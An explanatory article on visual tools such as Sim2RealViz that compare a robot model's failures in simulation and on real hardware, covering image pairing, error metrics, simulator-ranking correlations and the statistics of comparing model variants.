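# Tools for comparing a model's failures in simulation and in the real world, and how they mislead developers

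## What the tools show and which questions they are built to answer

Developers use simulation to train many of the models that steer robots and vehicles, but these models often do worse on real machines. The simulation gap is the difference between how a model behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the matching real situation. A few developer tools display this gap. They show the model's errors in simulation beside its errors in reality, plot them on a map, colour the parts of an image that seem to matter, and show several versions of the model side by side.

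Jaunet, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *SIM2REALVIZ*, describe one of these tools in enough detail to examine how it works. They built Sim2RealViz for robot localisation, the task of working out from camera images where a robot is and which way it faces. The task is a good example because it is simple: the model takes one image and outputs one position, which can be compared with a reference answer.

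### Why models that work in simulation fail in reality

Developers train robots in simulation mainly to save time and avoid breakage. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can need hundreds of millions or even billions of interactions. A physical robot would take too long to perform that many and might damage itself trying. Habitat, the simulator behind Sim2RealViz, renders up to 10,000 frames a second on suitable hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), notes that simulation is also useful for testing because developers can repeat a simulated experiment exactly, which they cannot do with a real robot.

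The survey also keeps apart two things that the phrase "sim2real gap" tends to blur. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap belongs to one particular policy, a model that turns observations into a robot's actions. The survey defines it as

G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the total reward that the policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A simulator can be wrong in many respects and still leave a small performance gap, provided the policy is robust to whatever is wrong.

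Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, though. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on a real, low-cost arm and in a simulated copy of its table-top set-up, using the same weights and the same 45 object layouts in both. The policies succeeded in 126 of 225 simulated attempts and 79 of 225 real ones, a difference of 47. But 67 pairs of attempts had different outcomes, with 57 succeeding only in simulation and 10 only in reality. A tool that compares matched attempts shows those 10 cases, which the averages hide.

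For a model that works from images, rendering and sensors are the obvious possible causes of a mismatch. Fast renderers assume an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, colour fringing and rolling-shutter distortion. Aljalbout and colleagues name Habitat among the simulators that compute depth from the geometry of the scene, typically as if the sensor were perfect. A real depth camera rounds its values, leaves blank shadows behind objects and performs worse in strong ambient light. Many simulators add noise of a fixed strength, but real depth noise varies with distance and surface.

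Differences in physics matter once the robot touches something, because simulators simplify contact to save computing time, and friction and mass are hard to measure. In Hickok's trials, one policy put a single object into a plastic bin in nine of nine simulated attempts and three of nine real ones. He attributes the low real scores on the bin tasks largely to the real bin, which weighs far less than its simulated copy and slides away when the arm knocks it. The simulator can also cause failures itself. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) covers 2,060 simulated attempts by one policy on 50 tasks. Of these attempts, 190 failed, and at least 52 of the failures contained a contact artifact, an error in how the simulator handled objects touching. Contact artifacts also appeared in 28 of the successes, so an artifact in a failed attempt did not necessarily cause the failure.

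A scan records a building as it stood on one day, so it becomes outdated as people open doors, move furniture and park bicycles in the corridor. It also has errors in geometry, texture and lighting, and in the alignment of the photographs that make it up.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) sorts such differences into four kinds and gives a check for each. Developers can find differences in physics by replaying the same commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses, and differences in observations by comparing the sensor data at matched states. The third kind arises when training does not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot meets, and the check is to break the results down by condition. The fourth arises when the simulator's success test passes attempts that a real user would reject, and the check is to audit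 that test. Sim2RealViz mainly helps with differences in observations. Its network predicts a position from a still image and moves nothing, so bad contact physics does not affect its results.

### The running example

The building is a modern office measuring 22 by 22 metres. Jaunet and colleagues scanned it with Matterport3D, which builds a three-dimensional model from 360-degree photographs, and loaded the scan into Habitat. They drove a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that records colour and depth, through the real office. They added a laser scanner and aligned its readings with a map exported from the scan. The aligned readings provide the reference position and heading, or ground truth, which has some measurement error.

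The model is a convolutional neural network, a kind that processes an image through layers of local filters. Its input is a single image of 256 by 256 pixels with four values per pixel, three for colour and one for depth. It outputs three numbers: the coordinates x and y and the heading α. The team trained it on 60,000 images from the simulator, taken at varied positions and headings with at least 0.3 metres between data points. Training minimised

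L = (1 − γ) Σ ‖(x, y) − (x\*, y\*)‖² + γ Σ |α − α\*| mod 2π

with the starred values as ground truth and γ = 0.3, so that squared error in position carries a weight of 0.7 and error in heading a weight of 0.3. Taken literally, the formula puts headings of 1 and 359 degrees 358 degrees apart, although a robot facing those two ways has barely turned. Either the notation is loose or the network learned headings with a seam at zero, and anyone reading heading errors off the display would want to know which.

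Sim2RealViz first shows overall scores for each loaded version of the model, in simulation and on real images. When the user chooses a version, the tool displays a set of summary charts. One is an embedding plot, a two-dimensional picture of the model's internal representations, with one dot per image, coloured by how far the image lies from its simulated or real counterpart. Other charts show the spread of headings and the number of predictions per room. Selecting a cluster or a room updates a floor plan of the office. The plan can show either the true positions alone, coloured by the distance between the simulated and real predictions, or the true positions together with both predictions. Hovering over a point opens the corresponding pair of images with heat-maps, which are coloured overlays that score each part of an image by a calculation on the model. The user can project those colours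 onto the floor plan. Users can also combine selections, for example to find the images in one corridor on which the model does badly in simulation and well in reality.

Much of Sim2RealViz's value comes from pairing real images with their simulated equivalents in advance. The three robotics experts whom the team interviewed beforehand found failures by checking statistics or replaying video of a drive, then searched the simulator by hand for an equivalent image.

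### Three questions about generalisation

Asking whether a model works in the real world covers at least three questions: whether it works in the same place when the images are real, whether it still works there after the place has changed, and whether it works in a new place.

Jaunet and colleagues state that they do not focus on unseen environments, because simulating the building in which the robot drives lets them measure the gap between simulation and reality precisely. The task almost requires this choice, since the network gives its answers as coordinates in one particular office, and those coordinates would be meaningless in another building.

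Their data cannot answer the two remaining questions separately. The real images come from two drives, several months apart and at different times of day, through an office where things had moved since the scan. A large error on a real image may therefore come from the camera or the light, or from a door that someone has closed since the scan, and the distance between two predictions does not show which. To isolate the effect of real images, a team would have to record them soon after scanning, before anything moved.

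Measuring the effect of a single change requires keeping everything else fixed. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) does this for policies with matched pairs of scenes that share an instruction but differ by a moved target, a new obstacle or added clutter. It reports fourteen policy evaluations on the same 8,000 cases. All of them ran in simulation, so the results don't show how the policies handle real images, and a human check that the changed tasks are still feasible is incomplete.

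Some evidence suggests that training a model on an exact copy of one place prepares it poorly for that place. *Physical AI* reports an experiment in which policies trained on loose variations of a scene succeeded in 90% of attempts in the real scene, against 25% for policies trained on one faithful copy. The experiment tested object handling. A localisation network must learn where the walls of a particular office are, so its training scenes can vary less, though a developer could still move the chairs.

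Hickok also mixes the questions in his recent work. He ran the real trials in a room absent from the training data, but the matching simulated trials used the standard appearance of the original set-up. The drop in success from simulation to reality therefore reflects both the change to real images and the change of place. Another test, in simulation, helps a little to distinguish these effects. Two of the policies, Galaxea 0.5 and GR00T N1.7, kept their overall success when the simulator showed backgrounds and robot colours absent from training. GR00T N1.7 still fell from 56% success in simulation to 24% on the real arm, so an unfamiliar background is unlikely to account for most of its loss.

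### Finding, locating and explaining a failure

Finding a failure means establishing that the model makes errors and how often, for which a score is enough. Locating it means establishing where the error occurs, such as in which corridor, at which moment of an attempt, or on which kind of image. Explaining it means identifying the difference that causes the error, and the usual test is to change only that difference and see whether the error goes away.

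The opening example in Jaunet and colleagues' paper combines finding a failure, locating it and explaining it. The display shows a point on the floor plan where the model misjudges its position on the real image, and the caption attributes the error to a closed door that was open in the training data. Developers can find this failure from the scores and locate it on the floor plan. The door is a plausible hypothesis, since closing it changes a large part of the view, but the light may have differed at the same spot, and the depth camera may have performed poorly there. The paper reports no drive past the same spot with the door open. For other objects, the team also edited the simulator, which provides a different kind of evidence from the display.

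*Physical AI* describes a hypothetical failure from diagnosis through retraining and testing. A fleet of robots opens drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pull keeps stalling, although the logs show no problem with how the robot reaches for and grips the handle. Engineers use the logs and a scan to build a simulated copy of the kitchen. There the robot reaches for the handle in the same way but opens the drawer, which suggests that the problem is in the simulated drawer rather than in the robot's vision or grip. Comparing simulation with reality can only narrow the possible causes. The engineers find the cause by pulling the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper, which reveals a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacks. They model both, retrain the policy and test it on drawers not used in the diagnosis, at that site and at others.

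The same division appears in work on robots already in service. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats detecting failures during operation and explaining a policy's behaviour as separate problems. An alarm can stop a robot in time even if nobody knows what went wrong. To explain behaviour, the paper studies how individual demonstrations in the training data influence what the policy later does.

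### What has changed since 2021

Sim2RealViz is an early design, and the models that developers now want to inspect differ from its network in an important way because they act. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how a policy receives an observation and an instruction, then outputs an action that changes what it observes next. In Sim2RealViz, each image is a separate test. But in a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task by a policy, a small early difference can put the simulated and real robots in different positions, after which their images no longer match frame by frame.

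The comparison then has to use something other than single images. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares the stages of the task at which simulated and real attempts end. It calculates the percentage of each that end at every stage, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum, which gives 0 when the two distributions are identical and 100 when they do not overlap. Two simulators with the same success rate can differ widely on this measure if attempts fail at the grasp in one and at the placement in the other. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) groups segments of many rollouts into recurring behaviours and links them to success or failure, so a developer can trace a failure to a behaviour, whereas Sim2RealViz would locate it on a floor plan. *PhAIL* (2026) has no simulated attempts, but it comes with a viewer that lines up the video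 of each real attempt with the arm's path and the commands sent to it.

Simulators have also changed. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) rebuilds the workspace from a phone scan using Gaussian splatting, which renders photorealistic views from any angle, and uses a separate physical model to simulate motion. Learned world models replace the simulator with a network that predicts the next image from the current one and the robot's action. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' scores in such a model and their scores on a real-world leaderboard.

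High agreement of that kind shows which policy is better, but not where or why any of them fails. It also does not guarantee that the simulated success rates are accurate. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulations in reconstructed scenes correctly ranked two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average.

Failures are also harder to study in learned simulators. An error in a conventional simulator can usually be traced to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, but *Physical AI* points out that in a learned simulator the error is spread across the network's weights. Demonstrations also contain few failed attempts, so a world model trained on them tends to predict that actions succeed, including some that fail on the real robot.

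## Matching simulated and real observations

The usefulness of a display that sets simulated errors beside real ones depends on how well the observations are paired. A paired observation is a simulated and a real input recorded at the same position and under conditions matched as closely as possible. Two images are enough to make a pair for a localisation model, but a pair for a policy must consist of two whole attempts at a task.

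### Making a pair of images

Sim2RealViz starts with real images. For each one, navigation software searches for the position and heading at which the laser scanner's distance readings best fit the map of the office. The simulator then renders the view from that position and heading.

Robots often build such a map as they drive, but Jaunet and colleagues took theirs from the building scan to make the reference positions more precise. The reference positions and the simulated office therefore share one set of coordinates. If the scan makes a corridor 10 cm too long, the corridor is also 10 cm too long in the map, so part of the error cancels.

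The virtual camera has to match the real one in height, field of view, resolution and depth range. Timing also matters, because if the robot is moving at half a metre a second, a laser reading that is a tenth of a second late puts the simulated camera 5 cm out of place.

Alignment errors show up as model errors. Suppose the model is perfect, but the laser alignment places the robot 20 cm east of where it really is. Given the real image, the model outputs the true position, which the tool scores as 20 cm wrong. The simulator renders its image from the recorded position, so the model outputs that position and the tool scores it as correct. The display shows a model that works in simulation but is 20 cm off in reality, the same result a real simulation gap would produce.

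A rotated map is harder to recognise because its effect varies from place to place. If the map of the 22-metre office is rotated by one degree about its middle, positions are correct in the middle but wrong by 19 cm at a distance of 11 metres. On the floor plan, the model would seem to get worse towards the outer walls. Errors in the virtual camera's heading also matter, since turning it two degrees too far shifts an object five metres away by 17 cm.

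Developers can check the map's alignment by stopping the robot on a few floor marks whose positions they have measured by hand. They can also average the real errors as vectors, not just their lengths. A misaligned map shifts all the errors in one area in the same direction, but a biased model can do that too, so the floor marks are the better test.

Jaunet and colleagues give no figure for their alignment error. Some of the model's mistakes, such as placing the robot in the wrong half of the office, are far too large for misalignment to explain. Differences of 20 or 30 cm are harder to interpret without that figure.

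### Three distances

Each pair yields three positions: the reference position p\*, the prediction from the simulated image p_sim, and the prediction from the real image p_real. There are three distances between them:

simulated error = ‖p_sim − p\*‖

real error = ‖p_real − p\*‖

prediction gap = ‖p_sim − p_real‖

One floor-plan mode in Sim2RealViz colours each point by the prediction gap. This shows where the model's predictions for the two images differ, but not whether either is correct. The table gives four cases, measured in metres, all with the reference position at (2, 3).

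| Case | Simulated prediction | Real prediction | Simulated error | Real error | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the same way on both images | (6, 3) | (6.2, 3) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong only on the real image | (2.1, 3) | (6.2, 3) | 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrong in opposite directions | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Perfect model, reference 0.2 m off | (2, 3) | (2.2, 3) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

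A model that is 4 metres wrong on both images has the same prediction gap as a perfect model with a slightly misplaced reference, so the two points would look identical on a map coloured by the gap. A model that predicted the middle of the office for every image would have a gap of zero everywhere.

The three distances form the sides of a triangle, so the gap is never larger than the sum of the two errors. A gap of 4 metres therefore means that at least one prediction is wrong by 2 metres or more. The gap is also never smaller than the difference between the errors, so a small gap shows only that the two errors are about the same size.

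Failures of transfer appear as points with a small simulated error and a large real one. Where both errors are large, the model has not learned that part of the office even in simulation, so the problem needs a different response. The user can tell these cases apart by switching the floor plan to the mode that draws both predictions. Headings need the same three comparisons, with each difference measured as the smaller angle between the two directions.

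### Neighbouring frames

A single drive produces many pairs, but neighbouring frames are not independent samples. A camera that records ten frames a second while moving at half a metre a second takes consecutive images 5 cm apart, which show nearly the same view. If a closed door misleads the model in one frame, it will probably mislead it in the next thirty, so counting each frame as a separate failure would count one event about thirty times.

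Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. Take 2,000 frames from 40 stretches of corridor, with 50 frames in each and a correlation of 0.8. The effective sample size is about 50. The uncertainty in the average error is then more than six times as large as a calculation from 2,000 independent frames would suggest.

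One remedy is to keep only frames that are far apart. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole stretches of frames instead of single frames. *LIBERO-MAX*, the simulated benchmark of changed scenes, applies the same idea to robot tasks. It compares attempts in which the camera moved at the start with attempts in which it moved partway through. Each policy had 1,000 cases, but many were variations on the same 40 reference tasks, so the paper also resampled the 40 tasks as blocks. The difference between the two conditions remained.

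Frames from one drive amount to a single sample of the conditions, because the lighting, the furniture and which doors are open stay much the same throughout. Taking more frames therefore does not make up for having few drives. Jaunet and colleagues used one of their two drives to fine-tune a version of their model, so the real-world scores they compare come from the other drive alone and show how the models performed on only one occasion.

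### From single images to whole attempts

Small differences between simulation and reality can grow when a policy controls the robot. DROID, a widely used research set-up built around a single robot arm, sends the arm 15 commands a second, so a 20-second attempt contains 300 commands. If each simulated movement is 1 mm off in the same direction, the simulated arm ends up 30 cm from the real one.

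How fast the difference grows depends partly on the kind of command. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns video scans of real scenes into simulations for testing policies. They replayed recorded commands without letting the policy react, and compared the resulting joint angles. Commands that set a joint's speed accumulated more error than commands that set its target angle, because a speed error carries over into every later position, whereas a new target angle gives the arm a chance to correct itself. Jain and colleagues therefore tested only policies that output target angles.

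The simulated and real attempts can still diverge, because a policy may take a different approach if the gripper appears a centimetre further to the left. Developers therefore start both attempts with the same policy weights, instruction and arrangement of objects, and compare how the attempts end or how far they get.

Developers can compare two simulated attempts more strictly than a simulated attempt and a real one. *LIBERO-MAX* first records an attempt in an unchanged scene. It then restores the starting state and replays the same actions until the gripper comes near the relevant object, makes one change, such as moving the camera, and lets the policy continue. The two attempts have the same history up to the change, so any later difference results from it. Developers cannot do this between a simulator and a real robot, because the same commands produce slightly different movements.

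Developers can mix simulated and real components within one attempt. Jain and colleagues did this to find out whether images or motion caused the lower scores in their simulations. In one test, the policy received real camera images while the arm followed joint positions calculated by the simulator, and performance did not drop. In the other, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out its actions, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. For the one policy tested this way, the images were the main cause of the lower scores.

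### Two measures of agreement

Most studies of whole attempts ask whether a simulator puts several policies in the right order. They usually report two numbers.

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. If R_i is the real score of policy i, S_i is its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(S_i − S̄)²]

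The result is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Mean maximum rank violation measures how serious a simulator's mistakes in ranking policies are. Each policy's value is the largest difference in real-world score between it and any policy the simulator places on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is no such policy. The measure is the average of these values over all policies, so lower is better.

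Suppose three policies have the following success rates on a real robot and in two simulators.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Simulator 1 has a correlation of 0.88 with the real robot. It ranks B above C, although C is 10 percentage points better in reality. B and C therefore each get a violation of 0.10, A gets zero, and the mean violation is 0.067. A developer who relied on this simulator would pick the wrong policy, even though the correlation and mean violation both look good. The correlation is high mainly because A is much worse than the others, which almost any simulator would show.

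Simulator 2 halves every success rate but still has a correlation of 1 and a rank violation of 0, because neither measure penalises this. A developer who wants to know whether a policy is reliable enough to use also needs the actual success rates.

A correlation between simulated and real scores can be high by chance when it is based on only a few policies. With five policies whose simulated and real scores are unrelated, the correlation will be above 0.88 or below -0.88 about one time in twenty. With four policies, it will be beyond 0.95 in either direction equally often. Many published correlations come from four or five policies, so values around 0.8 or 0.9 are weaker evidence than they appear.

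### How well simulators rank policies

Jain and colleagues built six real scenes across two universities and a simulated copy of each. They name four policies in the main text of their paper but give settings for five in an appendix. All are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Each policy made 20 real and 50 simulated attempts in each scene and received a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed.

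The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. With so few policies, 0.81 alone would not be convincing. High values in all six scenes are more persuasive, although the same policies appear in each. With 20 attempts, the standard error of a policy's real score in one scene can reach 11 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar policies.

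Before the simulated tests, Jain and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each policy on a mixture of its original data and about 350 demonstrations recorded in 15 other simulated scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much fine-tuning also reduced it. Light fine-tuning seems reasonable for choosing between policies. It is more of a problem for diagnosis, because a developer who plans to use the original weights will be studying the simulated failures of a slightly different model.

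In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided fine-tuning on simulated data. Their system builds a simulated scene from one video and automatically estimates properties such as mass and friction. They tested five pretrained policies on four easier tasks. For three harder tasks, they tested three policies fine-tuned on real demonstrations. The mean correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.018. If they averaged the correlation across tasks, the value for each harder task is based on only three policies. Scoring the stages of a task separately raised the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.95, probably because one difficult stage can otherwise hide what a policy does well.

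Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS without the fine-tuning step and report a mean correlation more than 0.59 lower than in their own simulator. This does not contradict the figure of 0.9 from Jain and colleagues, who also found that PolaRiS works poorly without fine-tuning. In both papers, the people who built the simulator also chose the tasks and ran the comparison, so the results deserve some caution until others have repeated them on new tasks.

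*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators. It covers five vision-language-action models and nine table-top tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. The tests varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. The average correlation with real scores was 0.79 for REALM, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

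These averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena had a correlation of 0.99 when the wording changed and 0.24 when the appearance changed. A developer could trust it to show which policy handles unfamiliar instructions best, but could be misled about which handles poor lighting best. It also exaggerated the effect of layout. Changes of layout reduced the policies' performance most in VLA-Arena, while unfamiliar objects reduced it most on the real robot.

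The study also found that fine-tuning helps only up to a point. Ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with the real robot. With twenty, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse at showing which changes harmed them than it had been with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. This is a serious drawback for someone trying to understand failures, and they would not notice it from the policy rankings.

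### Agreement on single cases

The correlations above compare the average scores of different policies. A developer who wants to investigate a particular failure in simulation needs a closer match, in which the policy fails in the same cases in simulation as on the real robot.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) explains why agreement on single cases is often poor. Differences in appearance and physics contribute, and so does chance. Some policies choose their actions partly at random. A diffusion policy, for instance, gradually turns random numbers into a movement. Real trials also vary because nobody can put an object back in exactly the same place or keep the light constant. Two attempts from the same start may therefore end differently even on the same robot.

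Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time from half of its starting positions and 20% of the time from the other half, and the simulator reproduces these probabilities perfectly. If a developer runs one real and one simulated attempt from each start, the expected correlation between the outcomes is 0.36. Averaging 20 simulated attempts per start raises it to about 0.57. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from having only one real attempt per start, so more simulation cannot remove it. Averaging five real attempts per start as well would raise the correlation to about 0.82.

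Badithela and colleagues use a version of this remedy. They give the real and simulated policies the same random seed. For each real starting position, they also choose 20 simulated ones from a 2 cm by 2 cm box around it, run the policy from each and average the scores. This takes no extra robot time, but it loses some detail, since a failure that occurs only when the object is in one corner of the box lowers the average just slightly. Developers also no longer have a single simulated video to watch beside the real one.

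Tests of the method used a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Two policies controlled the arm. One was a diffusion policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, a more general model fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. The table gives averages over repeated draws of 60 pairs.

| Experiment | Correlation | Mean real score | Mean simulated score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated |
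|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The correlation of −0.05 reflects how little variation there was to predict, since π0 almost always succeeded on the three easier positions, both in reality and in simulation. The simulation was still useful for showing that the policy was good, but it did not identify the rare real failures, which a developer would most want to understand.

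The method is meant to estimate a policy's real success with fewer real trials. In its simplest form, it takes the average score from many extra simulations and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs. For the diffusion policy, the paired scores averaged 0.246 in the real world and only 0.188 in simulation. Adding this difference to the extra simulations' average of 0.174 corrects for the simulator's low scores and gives an estimate of 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

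The extra simulations help only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. This was true in the first two experiments, where the method reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly 20 to 25%, but not in the third, where it gave no reduction. Developers can check this on a small set of pairs before running a large set of simulations.

### The same success rate with different failures

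A policy can have the same success rate in simulation and in reality with almost no failures in common. Suppose it makes 100 paired attempts and fails 20 times in each setting, so both success rates are 80%. All 20 failures will match if the simulator reproduces every real failure, but only about four will match by chance if the failures are unrelated, since 20% of 20 is four.

If only four starts lead to failure both in simulation and on the real robot, the other 16 of the 20 simulated failures come from starts where the robot succeeded, and 16 real failures never appear in simulation. A developer using the simulator to fix the policy could repair every simulated failure and see little improvement on the robot.

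A low overlap can mean that the policy fails at random rather than that the simulator is wrong. The developer can check by running the simulation twice with different seeds. If the two simulated runs share only about four failures, even a perfect simulator would have a similarly low overlap with the real robot. If they share 18, the failures are repeatable, and the low overlap with the real robot points to something the simulator gets wrong or leaves out.

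Hickok's 225 paired attempts on the low-cost arm, described earlier, allow the same calculation. There were 99 failures in simulation and 146 in reality, and 89 pairs failed in both. Chance alone would give about 64 shared failures, and the maximum possible was 99. The high overlap may partly reflect the pooling of five policies and several tasks, since a weak policy or a hard task produces failures in both settings whether or not the causes are the same. The overlap should therefore also be calculated separately for each policy and task.

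*LIBERO-MAX* gives an example, though both of its conditions are simulated. A policy called HiMem-WAM attempted 1,000 cases with the camera in its usual place, and the same cases with the camera moved partway through. It succeeded in 72.5% of the unchanged cases and 72.6% of the changed ones. A developer who compared only these rates would miss that 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. Another 208 cases failed in both conditions, compared with about 75 expected by chance, so most of the failures had causes other than the camera movement. To learn how moving the camera affects this policy, a developer would need to examine the 133 cases whose outcomes changed.

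## Comparing versions of a model and plotting their internal representations

When a model does worse on real images than on simulated ones, developers usually try several remedies and then have to choose between the resulting models. Sim2RealViz helps by loading several versions of the model, which differ in training data, adaptation method or settings, and showing their scores side by side.

### The four variants

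Jaunet and colleagues compared four variants of their localisation network. "Vanilla" went from simulation to the robot unchanged. "DataAug" learned from simulated images with randomly varied brightness, contrast, hue and dynamic range, a technique called domain randomisation. "Fine-tuning" had extra training on real images. "Perlin" learned from simulated depth images with hand-made noise that imitates a real depth camera's.

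The remedies address different causes. Randomizing brightness may prepare a network for unfamiliar light, but not for a bicycle that is no longer there. Adding depth noise helps only with errors from the depth sensor. Fine-tuning can help with anything that appears in the real images, including temporary details such as the position of furniture. If only the depth-noise variant closed most of the gap, the depth camera would be the likely cause.

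The paper discusses real-world averages for two of the variants, both from the first drive. DataAug averaged 84% accuracy and the fine-tuned network averaged 80%. The fine-tuned network was trained on the second drive, so it may have learned that drive's lighting and furniture. Fine-tuning on the first drive and testing on the second would show whether dataAug still scores higher.

The paper never defines "accuracy". Predicted coordinates are almost never exactly right, so the percentage depends on how errors are scored. It could be the share of images placed within some distance of the true position, the share placed in the right room, or a score that falls gradually as the error grows. The code is public, so anyone who wants to reuse the figures can look for the scoring rule there.

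The rule can affect which variant wins. Suppose model A places 84 of 100 images within 1 metre and the other 16 about 10 metres away, while model B places 80 within 1 metre and the other 20 about 1.5 metres away. A wins by 84 to 80 with a limit of 1 metre, but B wins by 100 to 84 with a limit of 2 metres.

### Testing a four-point difference

Suppose accuracy means the share of images placed within a fixed distance, and the test set has 100 independent images. The first model gets 84 right and the second gets 80. Both are right on 74 images and wrong on 10. Only the first is right on another 10, and only the second is right on the remaining 6.

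The images on which the models agree carry no information about which is better, which leaves 16. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(16,10) + C(16,11) + … + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 14,893 / 65,536 ≈ 0.45

where C(16,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 images from 16. Two equally good models would therefore produce a split like this almost half the time. To fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the split would have to be 13 to 3 or more uneven.

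On 100 images, a lead of 84 to 80 can never pass this test, however the two models' results overlap. The models must disagree on at least four images to produce those scores, and even with only four disagreements, all in favour of the first model, p is 0.125.

If the developer has the error of each prediction in metres, comparing those errors image by image uses more of the data than counting right and wrong answers. It also does not require choosing a distance limit for what counts as right.

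### More images, more drives and more training runs

More images reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. If 1,000 independent images gave the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 60 and p would be about 0.002. Neighbouring frames are not independent, though, so 1,000 frames from one drive would provide much less evidence.

Further drives show whether the same variant still does better when the light and furniture change. Each drive gives one difference between the two variants. If the same variant wins all five of five drives, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06. If it wins all six of six, p = 0.03.

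Training a network several times shows whether the lead comes from the method or from one lucky run. Each time, the network starts from random weights and sees its training images in random order, both set by a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test of this effect on language models that changed only the seed and kept the data, settings and benchmark fixed. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which is the uncertainty that comes from a limited test set. The ratio may differ for a localisation network. The one in Sim2RealViz takes three to four hours to train on one graphics card, so checking the ratio with five runs would take less than a day.

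Developers can get more from each run by training both variants with the same seed and recording the difference, then repeating this with new seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) sets out this procedure, and *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends the same pairing. It works because

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

where X and Y are the two scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, the difference between unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 4.2. If the shared seed gives the scores a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to 3. Pairing helps only if the two scores do rise and fall together. A variant with random brightness learns from different images than the plain one, even in the same order, so the correlation might be close to zero.

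The three sources of uncertainty add up, and collecting more of one kind of data does not reduce the uncertainty from the other two. Suppose the true difference between two variants has a standard deviation of 3 points across pairs of training runs and 4 points across drives. With the image-level disagreement from the example above, the standard error of the measured difference is roughly as follows.

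| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One pair of runs, one drive, 100 independent images | 6.4 points |
| One pair of runs, one drive, 10,000 independent images | 5.0 points |
| Five pairs of runs, six drives, 100 independent images per drive | 2.7 points |

In this example, even 10,000 images from one drive would leave an uncertainty larger than the four-point lead.

A developer needs repeated runs to decide whether to adopt domain randomisation for future robots, but not to choose which of two trained networks to install on a robot, because that choice is between two particular sets of weights. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that comparing two families of models requires varying all their settings, because changing only the seed samples a small and biased part of each family. When the aim is the best possible model, it recommends choosing the seed like any other setting.

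Sim2RealViz also lets a user easily add variants by changing the brightness, contrast or colour temperature of the real images, applying the change to the whole set and saving the result as a new model in the overview. After twenty such attempts, the best setting will probably beat the original partly by luck. Developers can guard against this by choosing the setting on one drive and confirming it on another.

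### Comparing kinds of failure

Two variants with the same score can fail in different ways. In the office, the vanilla network placed many real images from the right half of the building in the left half. The dataAug network placed images from the right-hand corridor in the middle of the building, an area the robot cannot reach.

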